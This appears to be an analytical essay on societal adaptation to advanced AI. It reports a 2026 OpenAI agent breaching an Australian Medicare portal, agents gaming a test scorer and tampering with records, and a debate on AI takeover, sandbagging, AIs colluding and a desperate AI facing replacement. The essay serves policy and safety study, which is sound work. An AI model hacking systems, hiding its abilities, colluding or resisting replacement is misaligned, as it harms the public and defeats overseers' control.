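The other incident began earlier and took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct most of what followed. The table uses Australian dates.

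| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
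| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach becomes public in Australia | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 144 |

Services Australia did not act quickly, but it accounts for only about five of the 88 days it took to close the portal. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Its email, sent to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, went unread for almost 36 hours, and agency staff then needed a weekend and two working days to confirm the flaw.

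Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that those systems might never have found it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Australia therefore depended on the agent's developer for both detection and attribution, and a developer with something to hide might not have sent the email.

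The delay shortened after that. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing OpenAI had notified the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. By then, OpenAI had extended its automatic monitoring of agents in training. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. These are the company's own claims, and one prompt notification doesn't show that later ones will be prompt, but going from 83 days to two is the kind of adaptation that the Red Queen objection predicts.

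Both incidents were fairly easy tests, because neither set of agents appears to have been seeking power. According to the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer in their test worked so that they could fool it. The agent in Australia was looking for answers to a research question, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had arranged to get back in. The agents also didn't stay hidden for long once somebody looked. Those in the July attack tampered with records of their actions, but Hugging Face still caught the intrusion within days. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks without any known effort to conceal it. An agent trying to hide would probably have delayed detection, on which all the other steps depend.

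### How long laws take

Companies can pause a training run in a day, but governments usually need a law to force one to. Australian police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026). According to the same report, the agent broke no existing law and OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences.

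The Australian government plans a new AI regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. The review's wording on reporting was more cautious than the headlines. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese said that national standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how companies must notify the government. The legislation is not due until 2027, which is fast for a parliament but still at least six months after the breach.

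Pending laws elsewhere will take effect too late for the 2026 incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Some of its rules already apply, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date is 80 months after the proposal. If AI's hacking ability doubled every eight months, as AISI estimated, it would double ten times in that period. An Illinois law on AI in employment has applied since January 2026, but it covers discrimination by employers, not agents that break into websites.

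Even a law in force would have removed only part of the delay in Australia. A 72-hour rule, for example, would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the breach within 72 hours of learning of it. If OpenAI learned of it on 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August instead of 10 September, 26 days earlier. The 54 days before that would have passed anyway, because a reporting deadline starts only when the developer knows about the breach. To shorten that period, a law would also have to require monitoring.

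### Preparing before the harm

Governments can avoid some of these delays by acting before anything goes wrong. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, distinguish two ways to reduce the harm from a dangerous capability. One is to change which capabilities developers create and who gets them. The other, which they call adaptation, is to take the capability and its spread as given and change the rest of society so that the capability does less damage.

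They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make staff addresses harder to find, so fewer emails reach anyone (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise the emails and let very few employees see its most sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so stolen files are less useful to buyers (remedy).

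Bernardi and colleagues think controlling the capability itself will become harder as the cost of reproducing it falls. Training GPT-3, an early language model, took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Society will then have to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, and put them into practice while measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience.

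The last part of the cycle is often the slowest. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, institutions that lack money or expertise, and poor coordination between countries. They also warn that some damage may be irreversible if it goes unchecked even temporarily. One remedy they propose for a society that has handed important decisions to harmful AI systems is for government agencies to remove those systems from power, much as competition authorities act against companies. This would work only if people still controlled the agencies.

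In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner estimates how much time there is to prepare. A new capability at first requires the most expensive models and later becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to use. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. In that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can strengthen computer networks, stockpile protective equipment or plan for recovery. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers delay the open release of new capabilities and that researchers forecast dangerous ones earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

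Whether a buffer is long enough depends on what people need to do in that time. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop only a couple of years later. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models would be long enough to patch most important software, but not to pass a law or retrain the staff of every hospital. Toner acknowledges that if several threats arrive together within a few years, buffers may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

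She also says that her argument covers people misusing AI, not the risk that AI systems take over. A buffer protects against those who get a capability late, whereas a rising agent may be the first to have it. In both 2026 incidents, the agents were running inside OpenAI without its usual safeguards for public models, and an unreleased prototype led the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no buffer against that prototype, because the attack was its first encounter with it. Outsiders would have a buffer only if they could learn what a model can do while it is still in training, and if its developer kept it contained until they had prepared.

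## When AI progress could outrun adaptation, and when it could not

Even defenders who have time to prepare may lose if the leading AI improves much faster than their defences. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this happens. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI in 2027. In the version where nobody slows development, an AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control and covers prairies and icecaps with factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently to almost everyone, and activates them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

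In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) set aside the question of when superhuman AI will arrive. He objected that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely change. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so people defending against an attack in 2030 should also have far better tools.

### Buterin's case for the defence

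Buterin thinks that ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected would cut it another threefold, and even crude ways of strengthening the immune system would cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut spread 18-fold. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the measures would reduce that to one or fewer, and outbreaks would generally die out.

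The margin is thin, however. Buterin's own estimate is a 10- to 20-fold cut, and measles would still spread after a tenfold cut. If the tests missed a new pathogen, the threefold cut from quarantine would be lost, leaving only a sixfold one. He therefore also wants sensors that continually sequence viruses in the air, including unknown ones, to detect an epidemic that would otherwise spread unnoticed.

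He expects computer security to favour defenders in the end, because developers with good enough tools will find the flaws in their software before they release it. He accepts that if only the attacker has a superintelligent flaw-finder, it will find many flaws first. But the scenario includes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. He argues that if these copies could not help people write secure code for essential systems, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

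He proposes that people protect themselves from an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion by using AI systems of their own, running on their own devices and loyal to them, to point out manipulation. Supplying everyone in time would be hard, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions.

These defences work only if local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control run physical security, Consensus-1 cannot disable all their defences at once by hacking, and it has not persuaded everyone that defence is unnecessary. Under those conditions, Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he does not claim that people would win cleanly.

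### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it point by point. He agreed that a rival AI on people's side could build countermeasures in time, but he did not expect one to exist. In his version of 2028, the leading projects absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. The new technology of 2029 therefore comes almost entirely from AIs working towards the same harmful goals.

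He thought even a friendly AI only six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the friendly one had missed or sabotage its work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had a trustworthy AI. But he expected making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection. AIs would develop the defensive technologies, and if the best AIs were allied with one another, they could fail to produce the most important defence or produce a poor version of it. Competition among hundreds of companies might not prevent this, since the companies would train their systems by similar methods on similar data.

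Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, doubted that people build defences in advance. He asked why nobody had made an AI to talk people out of delusions they had developed while using chatbots. One missing product is weak evidence, and cyber defenders did get early access to the strongest hacking models in 2026 and used them to repair flaws. But they had clear targets and paying customers, which defenders against an unfamiliar danger may lack.

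Lukas Finnveden, another AI safety researcher, thought several hostile superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Tom Davidson was less worried, replying to Kokotajlo that building physical infrastructure across the world would take years and that a six-month lead would be small by comparison.

The exchange suggests five ways a rising agent could overcome others' adaptation. It could grow faster than they respond, hide its abilities, win with a single action that leaves them no chance to respond, exploit defenders' dependence on the AI they have to check, or cooperate with other AIs against people.

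### Growth faster than the response

If capability doubles every D months, a follower that lags by L months trails by a factor of 2^(L/D). The most widely used estimate of D comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In July 2025, Buterin put the doubling time at roughly seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months.

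| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 years | 11 | 64 | 4,096 |

The middle column shows the recent growth rate. Open-weight models that follow four months behind the leaders trail by a factor of 2. If a government drafts a law for today's AI and begins enforcing it two years later, the law will apply to systems that can do tasks 64 times as long. If growth became twice as fast again, as in the last column, quick repairs would still work about as well, but slow legislation would be too outdated to be useful.

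These factors measure task length, not power, so they are not odds of winning. In the ratio form of the contest function, a 64-fold lead wins 98% of the time if m, the decisiveness of a lead, is 1, but only 60% if m is 0.1, and the true value of m is unknown. A system also needs computers to run on, access to its targets, often physical materials, and reliability. An attack that requires ten tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, works about once in a thousand attempts, unless the attacker can retry a failed step unnoticed.

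Equal multiples of task length can require different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

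*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

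The writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's benchmark trend greatly overstates what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that the tasks AI completes in messy everyday research are much shorter than the trend implies. He adds that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the trend predicted.

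If Naam is right, delay sets followers back less in most kinds of work than the table suggests. Hacking may be an exception, because success is as easy to check there as in METR's coding tasks. So the four-month rate may be fairly accurate for cyberattacks but overstate how quickly AI is learning to run an army or a government.

### Research that speeds itself up

Adaptation would be most likely to fall behind if AI improved itself at an ever faster rate. The best evidence comes from a METR team that studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the team's main conclusion, that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the factor could be from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, it was 1.9,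 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but is very unsure of that share. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work speeds up the whole company by less.

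Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model to about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

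A twofold speed-up does not mean that the process can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a self-sustaining process would require. Its main feedback loop has three links.

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. They estimate that tripling research effort eventually triples efficiency, so that a model of given ability needs a third as much computing power to train.
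2. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about seven points.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort. If those seven points triple research effort, the loop is just strong enough to sustain itself.

The third link requires each point on the index to make research about 15% more productive. Above that threshold, progress accelerates even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues compared the threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that the company's models had gained since early 2025, that is about 9% a point. The staff probably overestimated, so the true figure was probably lower, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising.

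At 9% a point, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. An improvement that raises efficiency by 1% then leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AI could therefore roughly double the pace of research, as METR found, without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction, and points out that the loop can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. If each improvement led to another 1.1 times as large, the second would be only 10% larger than the first, but the tenth would be more than twice as large as the first.

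The loop could stay below the threshold if researchers lack enough computing power to test their ideas, high-quality data runs short, or the easiest improvements are soon gone. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but its investigators changed their minds about this several times and are not confident.

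The acceleration may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in tasks with checkable results, such as software and mathematics. In that case, attackers and defenders could both find software flaws much faster, while courts, parliaments and hospital managers would gain much less.

Faster research widens a company's lead only if its rivals don't speed up equally. Suppose two companies each double their capability every four months, and one is four months ahead, so it is twice as capable. If only the leader's research becomes twice as fast, it doubles its capability six times in the next year while its rival manages three doublings, and it ends the year 16 times as capable. If both companies' research becomes twice as fast, the leader is still only twice as capable at the end of the year.

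### Whether slow deployment protects anyone

New technology often takes decades to change the world, even when it improves quickly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the same of AI. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the work of building useful products and the time people take to adopt them. Electric generators were widespread for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

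Deployment is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not let them learn from crashes, whereas a chess program can play against itself millions of times in a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits to give people time to keep control of AI. A system would have to work well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and one that behaved dangerously would fail early. They think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people can stop very capable systems from acquiring it.

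These limits apply to organisations that want to use AI, but an attacker can ignore many of them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in Knight Columbia's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, writing that an attacker can cause harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". Their optimism about misuse rests instead on the argument that societies can strengthen their defences. They acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now, and that American governments have been slow to improve this.

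The test in minor jobs would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out. The 2025 essay also explicitly excludes military AI, so it does not cover how quickly armies would hand weapons and decisions to AI in a war or a tense rivalry.

Speed limits constrain an attacker that has to act in the physical world. Someone making a biological weapon has to get materials and equipment and learn skills that are hard to learn from text. An AI that killed the people who ran its power stations would soon lose its electricity, unless robots could run the stations instead. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 attacks only after it has built its own factories and robots, which fits Davidson's view that a takeover would require years of construction.

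Slow deployment therefore gives people some protection against a physical takeover and almost none against hacking. It also slows their defences. Buterin's air filters have to go into millions of buildings, whose owners must each agree to pay. He thinks that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install the filters by then. That would require owners and governments to let the second-strongest AI work as quickly as the strongest.

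*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. If the group is right, people will depend on AI sooner and an untrustworthy system will have more to exploit, but defenders will also have capable AI sooner. Which effect matters more depends on whether the AI that spreads is trustworthy.

### Hidden abilities

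Opponents cannot respond to an ability until they suspect it exists, so every month an agent hides its progress delays their response by a month. To keep it hidden, the agent has to underperform deliberately on every relevant test and keep its developers from discovering the deception by other means.

In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson suggested a way to catch an AI that holds back useful work. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI should have found, the developers would have some evidence that it was holding back and could train it to stop. He admitted that the developers might not make the effort and that the method might not help much.

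Kokotajlo replied that experts always disagree about which projects are best, so the AI could do impressive work and still omit the projects that would stop it. He compared the AI to a company that wants to appear responsible. Outside experts could list reforms that OpenAI has not made, he said, but few people conclude from this that the company is evil. Finnveden objected that OpenAI would probably change its behaviour if the government and most of civil society demanded it, and that a developer's staff could put similar pressure on their own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrust their AI, but he expects the leadership to trust it.

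Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model as well as its behaviour, and better AI can also help detect deception. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the advantage of seeing inside a model depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it.

The Medicare breach suggests the investment had been too small, since OpenAI was slow to notice even an agent that made no known attempt to hide. Nobody outside the company knows how well its newer monitoring would work against an agent trying to avoid it.

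Companies can also hide what their models can do. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the recent acceleration is visible only if one includes unreleased models. Anthropic could remove confidential material from METR's report, and the published version omits most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said the missing details could speed up other developers' work. Its secrecy may slow rivals, but it also leaves defenders with less information to prepare with. Giving outside evaluators continuous access to unreleased models, and allowing them to warn governments, would reduce this problem without publishing research secrets.

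### One decisive action

Most of the evidence that opponents catch up comes from contests with many rounds. If a single attack can kill or disarm everyone who might respond, it does not matter how quickly they would have learned from it. Such an attack requires a weapon that works almost everywhere at once, on the first full-scale attempt. People cannot rehearse this, so most of the argument about it is theoretical.

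Local control of defences, which Buterin prefers, makes a clean first strike less likely. Suppose 100 regions run their own defences and an attack has a 99% chance of defeating each of them independently. The chance that it defeats them all is only 37%. If all 100 buy their defences from one supplier, a single flaw may expose them all, which would raise the attacker's chance back to 99%. Buterin worries that governments will, out of laziness, rely on a single company such as the American data firm Palantir.

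An attacker could also combine methods. Viliam, another participant in the discussion, imagined an AI that spread a virus, poisoned the water, sent drones after the survivors and kept a list of everyone who had taken precautions. Good air filters would not help much against the poisoned water or the drones. If three independent attacks each defeated 90% of regions, one region in a thousand would survive.

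Demski thought it pointless to rule out particular weapons, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any people can describe. This is a reasonable warning about Buterin's list, but it does not show that some plan would succeed everywhere on the first attempt. Greater intelligence helps an attacker find such a plan if one exists, but it may also help defenders with their own AI look for it first.

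Whether partial failure would deter an AI depends on what it has to lose. Suppose an AI already has 60% of what complete control would give it, and would lose everything if its attack failed. It gains on average only if the attack has a better than 60% chance of success. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has almost nothing to lose, and might attack even with a 1% chance of success. Buterin's argument applies to an AI in a powerful position, so it gives little reason to expect that a weaker, desperate AI would be deterred. Promising to store such an AI instead of deleting it might make it less desperate, if it believed the promise and cared about being stored.

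Defenders who survive a first strike could still lose the war. Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, but he pointed out that a country like France could protect its power grid from hacking and still lose to robot armies from American and Chinese factories. Its chances would then depend on how fast each side could produce weapons, which again depends on growth.

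Kapoor and Narayanan would make biological attacks harder before a pathogen is released, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Buterin similarly prefers defences that protect everyone to systems that search for attackers, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it. Kokotajlo thinks some threats leave no choice but to focus on the attackers. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they cannot give everyone body armour, and he would likewise make sure that the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

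### Defenders who depend on the AI they must check

A company that asks its own AI to look for flaws in its security is relying on the AI to report them all. Demski's objection is strongest when defenders have nobody else to ask because the leading AIs are far better than any alternative and may share the same hidden aims.

People do not yet depend on AI to this extent. METR's staff still cannot leave the design of evaluations to AI, and Hugging Face had an open-weight model to fall back on in July. But this dependence will probably grow, because companies now use AI to help write and check so much software.

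Defenders do not always need an adviser as capable as the system they are checking. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, and software can verify a mathematical proof regardless of who wrote it. An untrusted AI could therefore write a secure program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a simple, well-tested checker could confirm the proof. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such methods, along with using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones.

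Even a program that meets its specification exactly can be dangerous if the specification omits something important, and Buterin accepts that such flaws will persist because human intentions are complicated. Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion, argued that a superintelligence could exploit errors in the checker or mislead people about what they had asked the checker to verify. Most decisions also come without a proof, so a president who asks an AI whether a rival country is preparing an attack has to trust its judgement or find another source.

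A second source of advice helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. If two advisers each miss 10% of dangers independently, 1% of dangers get past both, but if they learned from the same data and always make the same mistakes, 10% do. Buying advice from several companies therefore gives much less protection than it seems to if the companies train their models alike. Older models may be a better check, since a model trained before the suspect system existed cannot have copied its aims, though it will be less able to understand what the newer system is doing.

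Merging the leading AI projects would make independent checks harder to find, which Davidson gave as a reason to oppose a single national project. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that it is dangerous to treat one dominant AI as the only way forward, and he prefers international control over how countries develop the most advanced systems.

### AIs that cooperate with one another

Finnveden worries that even AIs from independent developers might work together. They would need a way to communicate, a reason to prefer one another to people, and some assurance that they would share the gains as agreed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together, but all came from OpenAI and had the same task, so this is weak evidence about what rivals with different goals would do.

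Davidson asked why an AI would not make a deal with people instead, since a single AI that changed sides could expose all the others. GideonF, another participant, imagined three hostile AIs that would each get a third of the world's future resources if they won. People might offer one of them 80% of those resources to help defeat the other two.

If the three AIs had a 90% chance of victory, each would expect 30% of the resources on average. The human offer would be better if the AI thought there was at least a 38% chance both that its side would win and that people would keep their promise. An AI that valued extra resources less as it got more would accept a much smaller share.

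Davidson thought people were better placed to make such promises, because they have courts and a record of following the law. An AI that conspires has already shown the others that it breaks agreements, and revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win. Finnveden answered that the AIs could each keep some power over the rest, so they would not need to rely on trust. He also thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of the future, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals, and that people might not.

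Ruthenis saw a more basic problem in that people could neither check nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, so it would betray them once it no longer needed them. That danger is smaller if the AI is only slightly more capable than people, or if it fulfils its promise first, for example by handing over evidence that investigators can confirm themselves.

Developers can make it harder for AIs to cooperate by limiting how they communicate, recording what they send, and training the systems that monitor others in different ways. They could also set up rewards in advance for AIs that report a conspiracy. Finnveden supports such measures but thinks it would be extremely hard to block every way of cooperating once AIs are far more capable than people. Two conspirators might then accuse each other, and people might be unable to tell which was lying.
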